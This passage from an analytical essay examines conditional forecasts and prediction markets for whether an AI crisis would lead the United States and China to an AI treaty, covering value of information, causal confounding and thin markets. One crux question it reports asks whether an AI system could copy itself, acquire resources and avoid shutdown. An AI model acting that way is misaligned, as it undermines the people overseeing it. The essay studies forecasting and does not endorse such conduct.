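Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has argued since the 1990s for betting on forecasts like these. In his *decision markets*, people trade on an outcome under each option a decision-maker is considering, and they get their money back on the options not taken. A company's board could compare the share price traders expect if it fires the chief executive with the price they expect if it doesn't. Hanson extended the idea to government as *futarchy*, in which voters and their representatives would choose a measure of national welfare and the government would adopt the policies that traders expected to raise it.

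Conditional markets penalize bad forecasts. An official who wrongly assures a minister that a crisis will bring China into negotiations usually faces no penalty, but a trader who pays too much for "treaty if crisis" loses money whenever a crisis passes without a treaty. Anyone who knows better can profit by correcting the price, including people the minister would not have thought to ask.

A market could also sell four shares, one for each combination of crisis or no crisis and treaty or no treaty, each paying $1 if that combination occurs. If traders shared the believer's views, "crisis and treaty" would cost 16 cents, "crisis, no treaty" 9 cents, "no crisis, treaty" nothing and "neither" 75 cents. If they shared the disbeliever's views, the prices would be 4, 21, 12 and 63 cents, in the same order. A reader can use either set of prices to calculate the chance of a crisis, the unconditional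 chance of a treaty and both conditional forecasts. A pair of conditional forecasts and a forecast of the trigger are therefore enough to calculate the unconditional forecast, and they also show how the chance of a treaty depends on the trigger.

The model question is not quite a decision market, because its condition is a crisis, which nobody chooses. A question closer to Hanson's proposal would depend on a decision, such as whether the United States formally offers China a mutual cap on training by the end of 2027. The US government could then compare the market's estimates of the chance of a treaty with and without the offer before deciding whether to make it.

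### Value of information

A question can be conditional and still not be worth asking. The Forecasting Research Institute measures how useful one is by its *value of information*, which is how much learning the answer to one question is expected to change a forecast on another. For a crisis and a treaty, the formula is

VOI = P(C) × D(P(T | C), P(T)) + P(not C) × D(P(T | not C), P(T)).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. For a new forecast p and an old forecast q, it equals p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q)). The result is how much a forecaster expects their base-2 log score on the treaty question to improve if they are told whether the crisis happened.

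The moderate starts at 16%. A crisis would raise the forecast to 34%, a change worth 0.140, and the absence of one would lower it to 10%, a change worth 0.022. Weighting each change by its probability gives a value of information of 0.25 × 0.140 + 0.75 × 0.022, or about 0.051. The maximum is 0.634, the value of learning whether the treaty will be signed. Learning whether a crisis will occur is therefore worth about 8% of the maximum.

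| | Treaty if crisis | Treaty if no crisis | Value of knowing about the crisis, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believer | 64% | 0% | 63% |
| Moderate | 34% | 10% | 8% |
| Disbeliever | 16% | 16% | 0% |

The moderate thinks a crisis would more than triple the chance of a treaty, but most of the uncertainty about a treaty would remain even after learning that a crisis had happened. The difference between the chance of a treaty with the trigger and without it has to be very large before knowing whether the trigger occurred nearly settles the outcome.

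The measure also gives low scores to questions about rare triggers. Suppose that the believer's 64% applied only to a much worse disaster with a 1% chance of happening, and that the overall chance of a treaty was still 16%. Asking about that disaster would score about 1.3% of the maximum, because the answer will almost certainly be No, and a No would change the treaty forecast very little. This is a reason to set the harm threshold in a treaty question below the level of the most frightening scenario, although a threshold that is too low would again include the drug-dosing scandals that no government would negotiate over.

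### The conditional-trees study

The best evidence that people can deliberately find informative questions comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's study of "conditional trees", which ran from May 2022 to October 2023. A conditional tree is a diagram of events leading to a distant outcome, with probabilities on each branch. In this study, the outcome was human extinction caused by AI by 2100, with extinction defined as the human population falling below 5,000.

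Researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and 3 superforecasters for about an hour each. They asked each person for events, usually at three successive dates, that were at least 10% likely and would greatly change that person's estimate of the risk. They offered $1,000 to anyone whose idea led to one of the most valuable questions. The institute's writers turned the ideas into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then gave conditional forecasts, first spending about a minute per question and then about 20 minutes per question on a shortlist. For comparison, most of them also judged ten popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold.

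Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative about extinction as the popular ones (p = 0.025). For questions resolving between 2050 and 2070, the ratio was eleven, but that difference was not statistically significant.

The platform questions were somewhat easy to beat, because the researchers picked them for how many people had answered them, and people often answer a question because it interests them for its own sake. The scores also measure how much the superforecasters expected to change their minds, which may differ from how much they would. Still, a ninefold difference is large, and it suggests that popularity is a poor guide to which questions are worth asking. One platform question, about restrictions on compute, scored only 0.13% of the maximum. The superforecasters may have thought such restrictions very unlikely, or unlikely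 to change the risk much.

The top-scoring question was about an AI catastrophe followed by an insufficient response. It resolves Yes if, by 2050, AI systems kill more than a million people within a year, an expert panel finds that no human in control intended the deaths, and a panel finds within two years that the world's response has cut the chance of a similar incident over the following three years by less than 10%. The superforecasters gave this a 6% chance on average, and the question scored 6.3% of the maximum. One person's strong opinion accounted for much of that score.

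The question combined the trigger and the outcome into one event, so the 6% has the same defect as an unconditional treaty forecast. Someone who saw a 60% chance of a million deaths, and a 90% chance of a good response if they occurred, would say 6%. So would someone who saw a 6% chance of the deaths but was certain that governments would fail to deal with them. The version that the institute later posted on Metaculus, described earlier, takes the million deaths as given, which separates the chance of a failed response from the chance of the disaster.

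One expert in the study came very close to the model question by proposing that a major AI disaster would lead to "very strong coordination" between the United States, China, Israel and others, who would put people experienced in existential risk in charge. The writers turned this into a question that left out the disaster. It asked whether, by 2050, there would be an intergovernmental organisation that verified AI standards, had a budget of at least $20 million, included the United States and China as members, and had leaders who understood the risks. A Yes would show that the two countries had cooperated, but not whether a crisis had come first. The question never reached the shortlist.

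The institute also asked seven superforecasters to estimate the risk of extinction in each of the 16 combinations of four possible events, and the survey form showed them the overall risk that their answers implied. Two of them gave overall risks about four times as high as in the earlier survey, up from 0.1% to 0.4% and from 1% to 4.2%. The surveys were at least seven months apart, so the increases may reflect news about AI as well as the exercise of thinking through scenarios. A treaty survey could do the same with two triggers, an incident and a capability threshold, which make four combinations.

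### What two camps learned from each other

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested whether the right conditional question would bring together people who disagree about AI. Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, and 11 experts who were worried about AI read, argued and looked for *cruxes*, near-term questions whose answers would change their estimates of the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried experts' median fell from 25% to 20%.

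One of the best cruxes resolving by 2030 was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that a system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of only about 5%. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that if a single question could settle a large dispute, the two sides would probably disagree less already.

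A treaty question is unlikely to do much better at producing agreement, and it would increase disagreement between some pairs of people. The believer and the disbeliever both start at 16%. They will be 48 points apart if a crisis happens and 16 points apart if none does, so they should expect an average gap of 24 points once they know whether one happened. Rosenberg and colleagues call such a question a *divergent crux*. It would still be useful, because the two never really agreed and later events would help show who was right. An observer who initially thought them equally credible would give the believer an 80% chance of being right if a crisis led to a treaty, but only 30% if a crisis passed without one.

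A crisis may also be more informative about a treaty than the 2030 cruxes were about catastrophe by 2100, because the time between the two events is much shorter and one could plausibly lead straight to the other. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the four main disagreements between the camps included how adequately society would respond to the dangers of AI. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates during the project said they did so because of the attention AI risk had begun to get from policymakers and the public after a capability milestone, the release of GPT-4.

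A forecast of catastrophe after a crisis reflects both how governments would react and what the crisis would reveal about the danger. In the conditional-trees study, the experts' estimate of extinction risk was 1.9 times as high if AI systems shut large numbers of people out of voting, banking, travel or the like by 2030. A reader asked the Forecasting Research Institute why such a warning shot would not reduce the risk by frightening governments into action. The institute replied that only four to six experts had answered each question, and that this kind of warning shot might not provoke a helpful reaction. It added that the worried group in the other project would have lowered its estimate after a series of escalating warning shots that killed many people or did great damage, mostly because these would frighten governments into action.

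Some experts' forecasts of extinction therefore already include implicit views about whether a crisis would lead to cooperation. A conditional pair with a treaty as its outcome would make those views explicit. It would distinguish an expert who thinks a warning shot would both reveal severe danger and make a treaty likely from one who thinks it would do neither, even if both give the same estimate of overall risk.

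### Conditional forecasts of nuclear policy

Conditional forecasts have been tested on a larger scale in nuclear policy, where the idea of states agreeing to limits is more familiar. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters, who typically spent nine hours on two surveys a month apart. Participants estimated the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045, then re-estimated it assuming that various events had happened or that governments had adopted various policies. The median expert's initial estimate was 5%, and the median superforecaster's was 1%.

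The median expert gave a Chinese invasion of Taiwan by 2030 a 25% chance and thought it would roughly double the risk, to about 10%. By the law of total probability, the risk without an invasion would then be about 3.3%. The median expert thought violent conflict between Russia and NATO would triple the risk, but gave it only a 5% chance. A rough calculation from these medians puts the value of information at nearly 4% of the maximum for the Taiwan question and about 2% for the Russia and NATO question, so the Taiwan question is more informative even though an invasion would raise the risk less. Many other events, including summits between adversaries, a North Korean nuclear test and even an accidental detonation, did not change the median forecast.

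Of the six policies, participants preferred a secure crisis communications network linking the leaders of nuclear-armed states, and "failsafe reviews", in which each of those states looks for ways its weapons might be used by accident. The median expert thought the network would cut the risk by 25% and the reviews by 20%. The experts estimated that all six policies together would cut it by 50%, and the superforecasters estimated 42%.

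Williams and colleagues also asked how likely governments were to adopt each policy, with and without $500 million spent on getting it adopted. Without the money, the median expert gave both the network and the reviews a 15% chance. With it, the chance rose to 25% for the network and 30% for the reviews. A funder can multiply each rise by the policy's proportional effect on risk. Starting from a 5% risk, spending the money on the network would reduce it by about 0.10 × 0.25 × 5%, or 0.125 percentage points, and spending it on the reviews by 0.15 × 0.20 × 5%, or 0.15 points. So the reviews look like the better investment even though the network is the more effective policy. On the superforecasters' numbers, the network looks better, because they thought the money would raise the chance of the reviews by only three points, from 7% to 10%.

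The same method would suit an AI treaty, with a crisis in place of the $500 million. Forecasters would estimate how likely a cap on training was with and without the crisis, and how much the cap would reduce the risk if the two governments signed it. In the nuclear study, more than a hundred specialists answered questions of this kind at length, and their answers differed enough between policies to be of some use.

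The accuracy of these answers is uncertain. Most of the participants lived in the United States or Western Europe, with a sizeable group from South Asia but very few from East Asia, Eastern Europe or the Middle East, where most of the conflicts they were judging would take place. Williams and colleagues consider the sample small for drawing statistical conclusions, and acknowledge that their six policies may not represent every school of thought. The participants also expected governments to reject both of their favourite policies, so the forecasts that assume those policies are adopted may never be tested.

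## The objection that a conditional gap does not measure the effect of a crisis

Suppose forecasters get both branches of a conditional pair exactly right, and the United States and China sign a treaty in 27% of the futures with a serious AI crisis and 16% of the futures without one. This 11-point gap could appear even if crises had no effect on treaties, though most readers would conclude that a crisis raises the chance of a treaty by that amount.

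The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight argues in *Prediction market does not imply causation* (2022) that conditional markets have the same weakness as observational studies. People who bet on an outcome under two conditions are estimating a correlation, and they can estimate it perfectly without learning what causes what. Anders_H made much the same argument in *Prediction Markets are Confounded* (2015). Hanson's slides for a 2002 talk, *Conditional Markets*, list "decision selection bias" among the potential problems with his own proposal.

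### Observing a crisis and causing one

P(T | C) is the chance of a treaty among the futures in which a crisis happens. Statisticians write P(T | do(C)) for something different, the chance of a treaty if someone stepped in and made a crisis happen while changing nothing else. The effect of a crisis is

P(T | do(C)) − P(T | do(not C)),

while the conditional gap is

P(T | C) − P(T | not C).

The two are equal if the outcome has no influence on the trigger and no third factor influences both.

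The 27% and the 16% come from an example that breaks the second requirement. Fast and slow AI progress are equally likely. If progress is fast, a crisis has a 60% chance and a treaty a 30% chance. If progress is slow, each has a 10% chance. Once the pace is fixed, a crisis makes no difference to whether governments sign. In 1,000 imaginary futures, that gives:

| | Futures with a crisis | Treaties in those futures | Futures without a crisis | Treaties in those futures |
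|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | 300 | 90 | 200 | 60 |
| Slow progress | 50 | 5 | 450 | 45 |
| Total | 350 | 95 (27%) | 650 | 105 (16%) |

The whole gap exists because a crisis is a sign of fast progress, which makes treaties more likely. Progress is fast in 86% of the futures with a crisis and 31% of those without one. Governments would sign 200 treaties whether someone caused a crisis in all 1,000 futures or prevented every crisis.

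Anders_H built a similar example around an American election and a possible North Korean nuclear attack. The world is in one of seven equally likely states, and in each the election result makes no difference to whether the attack happens. Making either candidate win would leave the chance of an attack at 2/7. But both an attack and a win for Hillary Clinton are more likely if Kim Jong Un stays in power, so the chance of an attack is 1/3 given that she wins and 1/4 given that Jeb Bush does. Traders who know all this, and agree that the election has no effect, would still lose money by pricing the two conditions equally, because the contracts pay out on what happens after each result, not on what the result causes.

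This objection does not make the 27% a bad forecast. A company that exports AI chips may want to know how likely a treaty will be once a crisis has happened, and for that it needs P(T | C), not P(T | do(C)). This reply is stronger for crises than for most conditions, because nobody chooses to have a crisis, and Dynomight is mainly warning people who would use conditional prices to choose between options.

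Ministers do choose how hard to work at preventing a crisis, though. An official who mistook the gap in the example for an effect would think that preventing every crisis would lower the chance of a treaty from 20% to 16%, when it would stay at 20%. People also usually want to use these questions to test a causal hunch, that a disaster would push governments into an agreement.

The 27% forecast may also become out of date, because it is right for someone who doesn't yet know how fast AI will progress. By the time a crisis comes, the chip exporter will probably have a good idea of the pace, and the right forecast will be close to 30% or 10%. In the example, the crisis itself would change neither figure.

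### Causes that crises and treaties share

The pace of AI progress is the most obvious common cause. Faster progress puts powerful systems into use before people understand them and also gives governments more reason to negotiate.

Government attention can also confound the comparison. An alarmed government may investigate more accidents, attribute more of them to AI and assign more diplomats to a treaty, which would widen the gap. But it may also regulate its own developers well enough to prevent a crisis. Treaties would then be more common in cases without a crisis, which would narrow the gap.

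Relations between the United States and China probably make the gap too small. Two governments in a race may put AI into weapons and power grids before it is ready, and they are also unlikely to sign anything with each other. Suppose that relations are equally likely to be tense or calm, and that a crisis really does double the chance of a treaty in either case:

| | Chance of a crisis | Treaty if crisis | Treaty if no crisis |
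|---|---|---|---|
| Tense relations | 40% | 4% | 2% |
| Calm relations | 10% | 20% | 10% |

Causing a crisis would raise the chance of a treaty from 6% to 12%. But the conditional forecasts would be 7.2% with a crisis and 6.8% without, so a reader would naturally think that crises hardly matter. The gap is this small because 80% of the crises happen when relations are tense and a treaty is unlikely anyway.

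All of these causes would affect any real forecast at once. The gap could be larger or smaller than the effect of the crisis, and there is no standard correction.

### When the treaty comes first

Dynomight also uses a treaty as an example, but with the treaty as the condition. In the example, traders think carbon emissions are more likely to rise if a climate treaty becomes law than if it doesn't. They may think so because they expect the treaty to backfire, or because they believe rising emissions would frighten voters into demanding a treaty that then has no effect.

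An AI treaty could likewise help produce the crisis that people later credit with causing it. Negotiators who want to check on each other may agree to make companies report incidents, which brings out accidents that the companies would otherwise have settled quietly. If faulty medical software kills one person at each of fifty hospitals, nobody may notice a crisis until an inspector adds up the deaths. The trigger would then resolve Yes because of the treaty or the talks that led to it.

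A rule that counts only signatures after the trigger would still include cases in which talks begin, the talks reveal the deaths, and the governments sign a year later. In those cases, the talks cause both the trigger and the outcome.

Dynomight makes a similar point about markets that predict a company's share price if it fires its chief executive. If traders bet on the price two years from now given a firing next month, the later price can't have caused the firing. But a billionaire who hates the chief executive might have just bought the company, planning to fire him and then run it into the ground. The firing would then be a sign of trouble even if the chief executive was terrible at his job.

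### Triggers that already include a reaction

The 2023 workshop's trigger required a statement of concern from a senior official. That requirement built the first step of a response into the trigger and also selected futures in which leaders were worried before the disaster happened.

A hypothetical set of 1,000 futures, all containing the same disaster, shows how much this can matter. Leaders were already alarmed about AI in 250 of them. In those futures, they make a public statement 80% of the time and sign a treaty 20% of the time. In the other 750, the figures are 20% and 2%. In both groups, the statement has no influence on whether they sign. The chance of a treaty is then about 12% in the futures where leaders make a statement and 3% where they don't. This gap comes from the leaders' earlier alarm, not from the disaster, which is the same in every future.

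The leaders' earlier alarm is a common cause here, but the question writer has made the problem worse by building a political choice into the trigger, because a choice reveals something about the people who make it. In an example from Dynomight, traders in a 2022 play-money market gave an 18% chance that someone would launch a nuclear weapon in combat that year if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine. Their other prices implied 5.4% if it didn't. The likeliest explanation for the gap is that traders feared clashes between NATO and Russian planes. But a no-fly zone would also show that NATO's leaders were more aggressive than people had thought, and aggressive leaders might escalate the war in other ways.

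A trigger based on deaths is better in this respect, because a company or government can't meet it just by declaring that fifty people have died. It still depends on somebody attributing the deaths to AI, so attention and reporting can influence it, though less than they influence a minister's decision to speak.

Capability thresholds have a different problem, which is that reaching one depends much more on the pace of AI progress than an incident does. An incident depends partly on luck, such as whether an engineer notices a faulty update before it reaches a hospital, and this luck is useful because it is unrelated to the causes of treaties. Suppose a threshold has a 90% chance of being reached under fast progress and a 10% chance under slow progress, and the treaty figures from the first example stay the same. The chance of a treaty is then 28% with the trigger and 12% without it. This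 16-point gap is larger than the 11-point gap for a crisis, though neither trigger has any effect on a treaty in these examples.

The effect of reaching a threshold is also harder to define, because a capability and its announcement can have different effects. A question about a capability milestone has to specify which of the two it means. An announcement could frighten a government that knew nothing about the model, while an intelligence agency might learn of the capability without one. A company may also be more willing to announce a dangerous capability when it already expects governments to regulate, so if the trigger is the announcement, it may partly reflect existing politics.

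### Hanson's defence

Hanson accepts that conditional and causal estimates can differ but thinks the problem is manageable. In *Decision Selection Bias*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he argues that they differ only when the decision-makers use information that market prices lack. He imagines a company whose board knows exactly what the shares would be worth with and without the chief executive, while traders have only a rough idea. The board fires the chief executive only when that is the better choice, so the traders' conditional prices reflect the board's hidden knowledge as well as the effect of the firing. In his worst case, this makes keeping the chief executive look better when firing would be better, but he thinks such reversals are rare.

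Dynomight proposed a thought experiment to show how wrong prices could be. Coin A has a 60% chance of landing heads. Coin B always lands on the same side, and there is a 59% chance that side is heads. Traders can buy a contract on either coin that pays $1 if the coin lands heads. The organisers will flip only the coin whose contract has the higher price and refund everyone who bought the other contract. A day before trading ends, they reveal which side coin B lands on.

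Coin A is the better bet by one percentage point, but before the reveal traders should be willing to pay more for B. If B always lands heads, its price will rise, the organisers will flip it and the contract will pay $1. If it always lands tails, its price will collapse and the buyers will get their money back. Someone who buys B at price q therefore expects a profit of about 0.59 × (1 − q), which is positive at any price below a dollar.

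*Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* covers how Bolton Bailey, a Manifold user, ran the experiment as a play-money market in 2025. Dynomight reported that traders bid coin B far above coin A, as predicted, but that the prices were right by the time trading ended, when anyone would have used them to choose a coin.

Dynomight then described rules under which the error would last. Each day, the organisers pick a random number from 1 to 30. If it is 1, they settle the markets at once, and if it is 2, they reveal the truth about coin B. Because the markets can close on any day, coin B's price can be far too high up to the decision.

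In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson calculates the prices for both versions and agrees that they would be badly wrong. But he argues that the error arises only if traders set a price, new information then comes out, and somebody makes the decision after that. When nobody knows which day the decision will come, he proposes treating each day as a separate decision, with a new market just before it that offers coin A, coin B or waiting. More generally, he advises organisations to let insiders trade and to announce when they are about to decide.

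This is a reasonable defence of using conditional markets for decisions. The US government could follow Hanson's advice if it wanted to know whether offering China a mutual cap on training would lead to a treaty. Officials who knew about the negotiations could trade, and the government could announce the date of its decision.

Hanson's three steps will nearly always come in the wrong order for crises. People might forecast a conditional pair in 2026, learn over the next year how fast AI is progressing, and then see a crisis in 2028. Nobody decides to have a crisis, so nobody can schedule it or trade on the reasons for the decision. His reply therefore helps little with the model question, and the crisis pair is justified mostly by its use for prediction.

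But his diagnosis suggests that the less forecasters have left to learn about the common causes, the closer the conditional gap should be to the effect. If forecasters in the first example already knew that progress was fast, they would forecast 30% on both branches and the false gap would disappear. A pair of conditional forecasts about a crisis next month would probably be less misleading than a pair about a crisis before 2029.

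### Paying for honest answers

Computer scientists have studied the related problem of how to keep forecasters honest when their forecasts influence a decision. In *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010), Othman and Sandholm considered a decision-maker who always takes the action with the best forecast. They found that a single expert can have an incentive to reveal the best action, but that no scoring rule makes honest forecasting the best policy for everyone in a market.

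Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (2011), illustrate the difficulty with the example of a manager hiring one of two software developers. The market gives developer A a 60% chance of finishing a project on time and developer B an 80% chance. An expert agrees about B but thinks A's chance is 70%. The expert can earn a reward only for correcting the forecast for A, and only if the manager hires A. The expert therefore gains by pushing the forecast for B below 70%. The manager then hires the developer who is less likely to finish on time, and nobody scores the false forecast for B because B never does the project.

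Their main theorem extends Othman and Sandholm's result. A scoring rule that makes honesty the uniquely best choice for each forecast exists if and only if the decision-maker gives every available action some chance of being taken. One way to build such a rule is to start with an ordinary proper score and divide it by the probability of the action taken. If d(a) is the chance of taking action a, and s(a) is the expected ordinary score for the forecast about that action, the expert's total expected score is

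Σ d(a) × s(a) / d(a) = Σ s(a).

When an action with a 1% chance is chosen, experts earn 100 times the usual score. This makes up for how rarely it is chosen, so they gain nothing by influencing the choice.

The manager must therefore be willing to hire the worse developer now and then. Making that choice rarer doesn't solve the problem, because as its probability approaches zero, rewards become more erratic and the organiser's maximum possible loss grows without limit. Chen and colleagues also doubt that people would believe a manager's promise to choose at random, since managers want the faster developer. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) looks for a way to avoid the need for random choice.

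These results matter less for the model question than they might seem to. According to *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets*, experts with no stake in the decision have this incentive to mislead only if some markets may end in refunds and the prices influence which ones do. A crisis pair meets the first condition but not the second, because a forecast about treaties doesn't influence whether an AI system kills fifty people. Ordinary scoring is therefore enough to keep forecasters honest, but in the example with fast and slow progress, the honest forecasts still differ, at 27% and 16%.

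### Randomising the trigger

Random choice solves the causal problem too, because the roll of a die doesn't depend on how fast AI is progressing. Dynomight suggests that a decision-maker roll a 20-sided die. On 1 to 19, all bets are refunded and the decision-maker can do anything, including follow the market's advice. On a 20, a coin toss determines the decision and the bets count. For an organisation that uses markets to decide which proposals to adopt, Hanson suggests randomly rejecting about 5% of those it would otherwise accept, since dropping a good change usually does less harm than making a bad one.

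Nobody can randomise whether an AI disaster happens, and it would be wrong to try. The alternative is to look for cases where chance decided what happened. Dynomight describes Hanson's idea of a market on presidential candidates in which bets count only if the vote is nearly tied, so that the winner is almost random.

The equivalent for the model question would be to compare disasters that narrowly meet the threshold with disasters that narrowly miss it. Luck may well decide whether 49 or 51 people die, but no government will sign a treaty because of two more deaths. The comparison would measure the effect of crossing the question writer's threshold. A useful comparison needs a case in which a small piece of luck makes a huge difference to the harm.

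### Conditioning on the pace of AI as well

If pace is the only common cause, forecasters can deal with it by giving a separate conditional pair for each pace. In the first example they would forecast 30% and 30% under fast progress, then 10% and 10% under slow progress. The effect of a crisis then comes from averaging over the paces, weighted by how likely each pace is before anyone knows whether there will be a crisis:

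P(T | do(C)) = P(T | C, fast) × P(fast) + P(T | C, slow) × P(slow).

This is 0.30 × 0.5 + 0.10 × 0.5, or 20%. The same calculation for no crisis also gives 20%, so the estimated effect is correctly zero.

Anders_H proposed this method and then argued that it would be impractical. People may disagree about which common causes matter, and the consensus may change before the question resolves. The number of forecasts also grows quickly with each added cause. If pace, US-China relations and government attention each had two levels, forecasters would have to give 16 conditional forecasts, most of which would never get a score.

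A question writer needs to control for common causes as they stood before the crisis, not for anything the crisis changes. If a disaster leads to a treaty only by getting presidents to pay attention, forecasters who compare futures with equally attentive presidents after the disaster will find no effect, because they have controlled for the attention that produces it. Controlling for the pace of AI can cause the same problem. LEAP's slow and rapid scenarios describe the world in 2030, by which time a crisis in 2027 might have slowed AI down. A measure of pace fixed at the end of 2026 would avoid this, but it would miss any acceleration between that date and the crisis.

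Even with these flaws, adding the pace of AI progress as a condition seems worthwhile. Pace is probably the common cause that forecasters worry about most, and four forecasts are not many to ask of an expert in a survey. If the gap nearly disappears at each pace, the original pair of forecasts mostly measured how fast people expected AI to progress.

### Asking for the effect directly

Researchers could also skip the conditional pair and ask experts how much a crisis would raise or lower the chance of a treaty if everything before the crisis stayed the same. Brandt and Segal's survey of foreign policy experts asked a similar question, but only about the direction of the effect.

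Nobody can ever score the answer, because a crisis either happens or it doesn't, and no one will see what the same two governments would have done in the other case. This is a loss, since scoring was a main reason for asking forecasters.

But researchers can ask forecasters for both the pair of conditional probabilities and the effect, and score only the pair. A forecaster who gives 27% and 16% but says a crisis would have no effect attributes the whole gap to common causes, and the researchers can ask which ones. If another forecaster gives the same pair but estimates an effect of 11 points, the two disagree about the effect of a crisis, which their scored forecasts alone would not show.

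### Comparing worlds that match until the crisis

A more concrete version of the direct question describes two worlds that are identical until the day of the accident. In both, a developer releases the same faulty update to software that controls a power grid. In one, an engineer notices and stops it. In the other, the engineer is at lunch, the grid fails and 60 people die. Forecasters estimate the chance of a treaty in each world. The pace of AI, the state of diplomacy and the presidents' earlier views are the same in both, so none of them can explain a gap between the two estimates.

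Only one of these worlds can happen, so the comparison is a judgement that nobody can fully check. The answer also applies only to accidents of that kind. The near miss might alarm governments too if they heard about it. Even so, the comparison stops forecasters from treating the crisis as evidence about everything else.

One-day changes in market prices can offer a rough version of this comparison, because very little else changes in a day. Marginal Revolution's *From Prediction Markets to Decision Markets and Beyond!* (2026) gives the example of a Democratic candidate in Maine who faced a new scandal. In one day, the chance that he would drop out rose from 9% to 96%, and the chance that the Democrats would win the election rose from 54% to 63%. Dividing the 9-point rise by 0.87, the increase in the chance that he would drop out, suggests that replacing him would raise the party's chance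 of winning by about 10 points. This assumes that the scandal affected the party's chance only by making him more likely to drop out.

The same assumption is risky for a crisis. Suppose that traders in the example where crises have no effect don't know how fast AI is progressing. When the crisis comes, its probability rises from 35% to 100%, and the treaty price rises from 20% to about 27% because traders infer that progress is probably fast. Dividing the 7-point rise by 0.65 gives 11 points, the same misleading gap as in the conditional pair. If traders had already known that progress was fast, the treaty price would have stayed at 30% and the calculation would have correctly given zero.

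So the price movement is most useful after a crisis that reveals little about AI itself, such as an accident with a system whose weaknesses experts already understood. Measuring it requires only an unconditional treaty market with enough people trading on the day of the crisis.

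## The objection that the data are too thin, and the case for unconditional questions

Treaty markets usually have few traders on any given day, and conditional markets have even more trouble attracting them. A bet on what follows a rare crisis will probably be refunded years later, so traders have little financial reason to put work into forming an opinion.

### What a bettor can expect to earn

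Suppose that a share pays $1 if the United States and China sign a treaty after a crisis. It costs 20 cents, and a bettor thinks it is worth 30. The chance of a crisis within five years is 5%, and if none happens, the operator returns the 20 cents. The bettor's expected profit, in dollars, is

0.05 × (0.30 − 0.20) = 0.005,

or half a cent. That is 2.5% of the stake over five years. On an unconditional share with the same price and the same 10-cent advantage, the expected profit would be 50%.

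*Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) compares long bets with a bond that pays 4% a year. Over five years, the bond would earn 4.3 cents on a 20-cent stake. Even a bettor who was certain that a crisis would produce a treaty could expect to make only 4 cents from the share (a 5% chance of making 80 cents), so the bond would be the better investment.

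Traders may therefore leave a badly wrong price alone. Suppose they all know that the share is worth 30 cents and care only about beating the bond. They will buy at a price q only if

0.05 × (0.30 − q) > 0.217 × q,

where 0.217 is the bond's return over five years. That requires a price below about 6 cents. Betting against the treaty costs 1 − q, and the same calculation shows that it beats the bond only if the price is above about 87 cents. Any price in between could last for years. For an unconditional share worth 30 cents, the range is only 25 to 42 cents.

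A crisis that meets the model question's threshold may be more likely than 5%. On the most likely reading, the LEAP forecasts imply about 16% by 2031, which would raise the expected profit to 1.6 cents, or 8% of the stake, still well below the bond's 22%. The problem is much smaller for ordinary conditions, such as which party wins an election, because the bets have about an even chance of counting.

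Traders in play-money markets give up no bond interest, but they still pay fees. *How I Learned To Stop Trusting Prediction Markets and Love the Arbitrage* describes a set of Manifold markets on whether Kamala Harris would win the 2024 election with each possible running mate. Its writer spent 140 mana, the site's play money, to raise the price for Gretchen Whitmer from 38% to 44%, and expected to lose about 3 mana in fees when Harris chose someone else. Manifold's politics newsletter then gave Whitmer four paragraphs because of that price. At the same rate, fees on the bettor's 20-cent stake would be about 0.4 cents, and the expected profit before fees was only half a cent.

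### How few people answer

The Manifold market built from the conditional-trees study, *Conditional on the following events, before 2100, will AI cause the human*, had two traders in May 2026. They had traded 230 mana across eight conditional answers, and the market runs until 2100. The table compares it with other questions about AI treaties and catastrophes.

| Question | Conditional? | People | Date |
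|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction, given various AI developments (Manifold) | Yes | 2 | May 2026 |
| US-China AI treaty, with and without a TikTok ban (Metaculus) | Yes | 11 | |
| Insufficient response after AI kills a million people (Metaculus) | Yes | 34 | August 2025 |
| Reason for humanity's survival to 2035 (Manifold) | Yes | 27 | July 2025 |
| International moratorium by the end of 2033 (Manifold) | No | 9 | March 2026 |
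| US-China agreement before 2027, one of several options (Manifold) | No | 10 | March 2026 |
| US and China both sign an AI treaty (Metaculus) | No | 26 | Autumn 2025 |
| US and China agree to limit frontier AI before 2029 (Metaculus) | No | 144 | June 2026 |

Removing the condition isn't enough to attract many participants. Two of the unconditional questions had about ten traders each, fewer than the number of forecasters on the TikTok pair. Only the question in the last row had the level of participation that more ordinary AI questions get. *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record* counted 10,497 forecasts on 64 resolved yes-or-no questions about AI, or about 164 per question, although one person can forecast many times.

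Kendiukhov, who created the moratorium market, lists it in *AI Doom Markets* with several of his other AI-risk markets and notes that many of the markets on the list are illiquid, meaning a small trade can move the price a long way. A reader replied that when traders can't benefit from a Yes, as with human extinction, the markets are in effect "mana-weighted polls". Treaty markets have less of this problem because traders would survive a treaty and could collect their winnings.

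Betting with real money helps, but it doesn't guarantee liquidity. Kalshi and Polymarket, the two largest prediction markets, have together handled nearly $100 billion in trades, yet Risk.net found patchy liquidity in their financial and economic contracts (*Liquidity on Kalshi, Polymarket ‘too thin’ for institutional use*).

### How accurate small crowds are

A small crowd can still be useful. Rethink Priorities' *How does forecast quantity impact forecast quality on Metaculus?* measured accuracy with the *Brier score*, the squared difference between a forecast and what happened, counted as 1 for Yes and 0 for No. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. On 163 questions that eventually attracted 32 to 90 forecasters, the average score improved as more people joined:

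| Forecasters so far | Brier score |
|---|---|
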